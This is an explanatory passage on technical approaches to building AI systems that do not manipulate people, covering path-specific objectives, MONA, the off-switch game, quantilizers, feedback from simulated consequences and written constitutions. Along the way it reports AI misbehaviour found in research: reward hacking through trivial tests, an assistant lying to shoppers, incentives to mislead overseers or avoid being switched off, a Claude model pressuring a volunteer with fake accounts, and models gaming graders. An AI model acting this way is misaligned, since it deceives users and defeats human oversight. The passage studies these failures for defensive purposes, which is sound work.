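Nayebi advises seeking consensus on a short list of values, which would make agreement easier. But a system that optimises hard for the list may sacrifice whatever is not on it, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, so people whose concerns are missing have good reason to contest the list.

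## Ways to build systems that do not manipulate

Developers can act against manipulation before anyone settles whose values should count. They can remove a system's incentive to change people, keep it uncertain about what people want, limit how hard it optimises, improve the feedback it learns from, or train it to follow written rules. Researchers have studied all of these approaches, mostly through mathematics, simulations and small experiments.

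### Removing the incentive to change people

A feed has an incentive to change its users' opinions when a path of arrows leads from its posts, through those opinions, to its score. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, describe a way to leave that path out of the score. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. A person's political beliefs are an example. The score for an action a becomes

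score(a) = reward for doing a, with the delicate part as it would have been under a default action

In the earlier example, ten angry political posts brought more clicks than ten gardening posts (6.7 versus 5) because the first angry post made the user more likely to click on later ones. If the calculation holds her tastes fixed, it predicts clicks on only 40% of the angry posts, or 4 clicks, so the gardening posts rank higher. The feed can still respond if an election gets her interested in politics, because the calculation then starts from her new tastes.

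Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the path, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him and collects the 10 points. An agent whose score assumes he is still on the path gains nothing by pushing him, so it takes the long way. However, if he ends up in the river by accident, the agent will take the short way, even if its own random error put him there. A feed built like this would also take advantage of a change in someone's opinions that it had caused by accident.

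Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on the simulated news service that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated readers' interests, but not their loyalty to the service, as delicate. Readers' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, the recommendations were about as accurate, and training took less than 15% longer. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated readers came to like whatever they saw.

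The main objection is that a system can change people without having any incentive to. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method is safe only if side effects are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that this may be true of political beliefs, since most people already cope with influences from many directions. The experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because its feed did shift opinions. Ward and colleagues agree that the method does not prevent echo chambers, but they point out an advantage over penalising a system whenever people's preferences change, because such a penalty gives the system a reason to stop people from developing new interests.

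The method also requires a causal model of how posts affect opinions and a way to observe those opinions. Designers cannot estimate effects that build up over several steps from experiments alone, so they have to add assumptions or use a simulation.

A simpler approach is to shorten the system's planning horizon. According to Carroll and colleagues, this rules out influence that takes many steps and makes influence with delayed rewards less worthwhile, but it also hides the later harms of influence, such as the distrust that clickbait causes. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

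Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to combine a short horizon with foresight that comes from an overseer. Training rewards each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later

The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to the overseer. In one test, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests, without anyone having to detect the cheating.

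MONA cannot prevent flattery within a single answer, and the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current step. MONA also prevents the agent from learning excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They proposed it for future systems whose plans people may be unable to judge.

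All of these methods can block useful help. A tutoring program scored as if its pupils never learned anything would get no credit for teaching them, and would score best by setting exercises they can already solve. One scored only on the next answer would get no credit for introducing a difficult topic. A designer could allow the program to change pupils' knowledge of algebra and protect only their moods and political views, but this would not work for a therapy chatbot, because therapy is supposed to change a patient's beliefs and moods.

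### Keeping the system uncertain

Another idea is to build a system that tries to do what a person wants but is uncertain what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such a system would let the person switch it off. The system can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20 to her, with equal odds. She knows which, and the system does not.

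acting = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5

switching off = 0

deferring = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5

Deferring to the person is best because she will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the system thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if the system is highly confident, although the advantage shrinks as its confidence grows.

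But people make mistakes. If the person in this example gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, deferring is worth 5 − 15e. Once she is wrong more than a third of the time, the system does better to switch itself off, which is harmless. The danger arises when the system already expects the action to be good and her judgment to be unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when people have limited rationality, a system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

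*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) argues that a system might not defer even if it is uncertain, partly because it may not value information. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. But the theorem assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to ask, because the answer could mislead it. Perfect updating also takes so much computation that real systems can at best approximate it, and an agent that knows this about itself may have reason to refuse information.

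Neth's other reason is that a person's answer may not show what she wants, because she might be lying, deceiving herself or misheard. In his example, an assistant called Rob considers booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to +90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, since there is a 90% chance that she wants the booking and it is then worth 45 on average. Rob should therefore book without asking if there is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is wrong.

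At an error rate of 2%, Rob would book the hotel whatever Alice said, so he could listen to her without deferring to her. Neth grants that if Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable, he is right to do this, since he has good grounds for thinking she would like the hotel. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify correctly what people want. They would now have to specify Rob's initial beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard. Failures might be rare, but even one could be irreversible.

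Manipulation is a further problem, because deference is only useful if the person's answer carries information. If the system can talk her into approving anything, deferring in the +10 or −20 example is worth −5, the same as acting without permission. A system that cared about her original interests would avoid manipulating her, since it would lose the benefit of her judgment. But a system that counts the preferences she ends up with, and can make her like the action in either case, can get +10 every time, while honest deference gets only +5 on average. This is the same problem as Bob's. Neth mentions that Rob's proposal might change Alice's preferences but sets this aside, and he notes that making an AI system willing to be switched off would not solve it.

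It is also unclear how to build such a system today. As Neth says, nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in the game.

### Limiting how hard a system optimises

A quantilizer picks at random among the better options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the system starts with a set of actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them, ranks them by its objective, and chooses at random from, say, the top 10%.

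Suppose people have 1,000 equally common ways of doing a task. The true values of 999 of them are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the proxy ranks these correctly. The remaining way is disastrous, with a true value of −200, but the proxy ranks it first.

| System | Chance of the disaster | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 0.1% | 4.8 |
| Picks from the top 10% | 1% | 7.4 |
| Picks from the top 1% | 10% | −11.0 |
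| Takes the best | 100% | −200 |

A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10% of human actions, as ranked by a proxy, can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was among people. Its expected harm is therefore at most ten times theirs, however wrong the proxy is. The same limit means that it rarely does anything brilliant. If one researcher in a billion would think of a certain cure, the quantilizer would choose it with a probability of at most one in 100 million.

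*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that narrowing the choice seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system suddenly fails. The table illustrates this, since a designer who had never seen the disaster would think the top 1% better than the top 10%. It is also unclear where a trustworthy set of actions would come from. Small risks add up too, since taking a 1% chance of disaster 100 times independently gives a 63% chance of at least one disaster. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they face the same kind of choice repeatedly.

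*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization on three simulated tasks with flawed objectives. In one, a one-legged hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimiser learned to lean over and fall. Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations did better than ordinary optimisers in all three tasks. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of them, and only one of the quantilizers clearly beat imitation in the hopping task. These mixed results came from small simulations, and the quantilizers only approximated the theoretical design.

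Quantilizers are a poor defence against ordinary manipulation because they only keep rare actions rare. Suppose 5% of human sales conversations use guilt, and these sell the most. A quantilizer that picks at random from the best-selling 10% of conversations would then use guilt half the time. It would be much better at avoiding a bizarre scheme that no salesperson would attempt.

Developers can apply the same principle to a language model that writes several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer version, which chooses among the answers by the same formula as Boltzmann rationality, with the reward model's score in place of a person's values. A high-scoring answer is therefore likely but not certain to be chosen. Khalaf and colleagues prove that for a broad class of selection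 methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. This makes it practical to search for the best selection strength, and their search method outperformed the standard approach in experiments. But the search needs some answers whose true quality is known, and these are hard to get for manipulation because the answers may have misled the people who judge them. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead makes the reward estimates more pessimistic, without retraining the reward model.

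### Getting better feedback

In experiments by Williams and colleagues, filtering the training data and adding safety examples partly backfired while the feedback still rewarded harmful answers. Developers can instead try to make the feedback better reflect what helps people.

One way is to ask for ratings after people have seen the consequences of the system's advice. Someone who rates a shopping assistant immediately is judging how good the purchase sounds, and the assistant can raise that rating by exaggerating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) removes this incentive by simulating what happens next and showing the rater the result. The simulation may be inaccurate, but its errors do not depend on what the assistant claims, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the buyer's expectations.

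They tested this with small Llama models that advised simulated shoppers on three products. The assistant could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. A shopper who bought nothing got a true utility of 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature got −1. Otherwise the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A larger Llama model played the shoppers and raters. Training used 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice.

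When the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero, meaning shoppers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the assistant falsely told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution. When it was trained on ratings given after simulated consequences, satisfaction and true utility both rose, and the assistant told the shopper that none of the televisions was suitable. Liang and colleagues found similar patterns for restaurant recommendations and course advice. In a study with real people, the new method improved participants' outcomes and satisfaction.

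Delayed ratings can still be wrong, because people may misjudge consequences too, or never see them. A customer can check a television's resolution, but no similar test shows whether a chatbot was right to encourage someone to leave a partner. Hindsight also doesn't help if the system has changed what the person values. Bob, once converted, would give the conspiracy videos an excellent rating. Delayed ratings are therefore better at correcting false expectations than at detecting changed preferences.

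Even an obvious failure can be hard to recognise from what users say. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a small language model was trained each night on how simulated users had reacted during the day. The users behaved fairly realistically, so some thanked the model politely and gave up. In two of five runs, the model scored 55 and 57 on its exams by day 14, close to the average of 62 for models that were told which attempts had succeeded. In the other three, scores fell to between 0 and 3 on the first day and never recovered. On the first night, each of those runs had trained on between one and three polite goodbyes that the system had wrongly counted as successes. Two of five runs still collapsed after a change that made the model wait for more lessons before training.

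Asking people to reflect can help, depending on what they are asked. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging system more often called its advice objective. A developer who asks which answer was most useful may therefore get different feedback from one who asks which system people want to talk to again.

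Developers can also correct the reward model after collecting the ratings. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) created pairs of answers that isolated faults such as flattery, padding and vagueness, and retrained reward models to stop preferring the faulty ones. This reduced the average disagreement between the models and people by 6.9%. The improvement is modest, and the method works only for faults that somebody has already identified.

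AI systems can also help raters by pointing out mistakes or warning them that an answer is trying to manipulate them. In the diagram from Ward and colleagues, this does not remove the incentive to deceive, because the rater's judgment still lies on the path from the answer to the score. The system being rated now also has an incentive to deceive the helper, and the two might even cooperate against the rater. One reply is that the helper only has to make deception harder than giving a good answer. To do that, it must keep up with a more capable system, and the diagram cannot show whether it can.

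### Writing the values down

Companies can also write a description of how a model should behave and train the model on it. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It allows appeals to emotion or self-interest only if they are accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It also says that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products on Claude may restrict what it does but may not use it to manipulate their users against the users' own interests.

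OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company has revised several times since 2024, tells its models not to steer users to pursue the models' own agenda. Its examples of steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising viewpoints. It also tells models not to flatter users or always agree with them.

Both texts focus mainly on how a model influences people, so they fit the process-based definitions of manipulation. Anthropic's test resembles the hidden-influence view, but Anthropic's rule against exploiting weaknesses would also cover a companion app that openly plays on its users' guilt.

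Developers can use written principles in training in several ways. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises its own answers according to written principles and rewrites them, and developers train it on the improved versions. A model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and its choices replace some of the human ratings used to train the reward model. Anthropic also uses its newer constitution to generate training conversations. OpenAI has trained reasoning models on the text of its safety rules so that they recall the relevant rule and reason about how it applies before they answer.

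*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) turns a written standard into a score. For half of its 1,000 training prompts, a judge model uses a written classification to score how helpful an answer is. For the other half, a judge model compares the answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example and rates its slant from 1 to 5. A balanced answer, rated 3, earns 4 points for balance, a slightly slanted one earns 2 and a strongly slanted one earns 1. However, the balance score is a proxy, and where the evidence favours one side, a model could score well by presenting the sides as equally supported.

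Published evaluations suggest that models follow such texts imperfectly. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. They used AI models as judges, and newer models may comply better than those tested. Long tasks provide stronger evidence of a gap. Claude Mythos 5's use of fake accounts to pressure a volunteer fell far short of the standards in Anthropic's constitution. Later Claude models did better, though they also suspected more often that they were being tested.

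Training on written principles still rewards whatever a judge approves of, so a model could learn to satisfy the judge without adopting the principles, as versions of o3 learned to follow their grader. But written principles can work where ordinary feedback fails, because a judge that applies them can mark down a flattering answer that users liked. They also give outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Explicit rules can have large effects too. Instructions to give only accurate information made models far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

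### Which approach suits which kind of manipulation

The approaches deal with different causes of manipulation. The table compares them according to how they work, not the results of a common test.

| Approach | Gradual change over many conversations | Flattery or deception in one answer | Habits copied from human text | An operator's covert goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-specific objectives | Yes, apart from side effects | Yes, if they protect the relevant beliefs | No | No |
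| Short horizons | Mostly | No | No | No |
| Uncertainty about what people want | Only if people's answers stay reliable | Only if people's answers stay reliable | No | No |
| Quantilizers | If people rarely do it | If people rarely do it | No | No |
| Better feedback | Not if preferences have changed | Yes, if the harm becomes visible | Partly | No |
| Written principles | In principle, but hard to check | Partly | Partly | If the rules bind the operator |

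Some of these methods might cover each other's gaps. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step plans but not for flattery, while ratings given once the consequences are known address deception within a single conversation. The two are hard to combine because MONA's overseer must not base its approval on what actually happened after the agent acted. In the MONA experiments, multi-step cheating could return when approval depended on outcomes. Simulated consequences might avoid this problem, as long as the agent cannot influence the simulation.

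A covert goal is different because the operator wants the system to manipulate people. An operator who chooses the objective can decline to use a safer one, so the methods in the first five rows offer no protection. Written principles help only while the developer controls the model and puts its own rules above the operator's instructions. Someone who downloads an open model can train those rules away. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a few thousand bad examples were enough to change a model's character.
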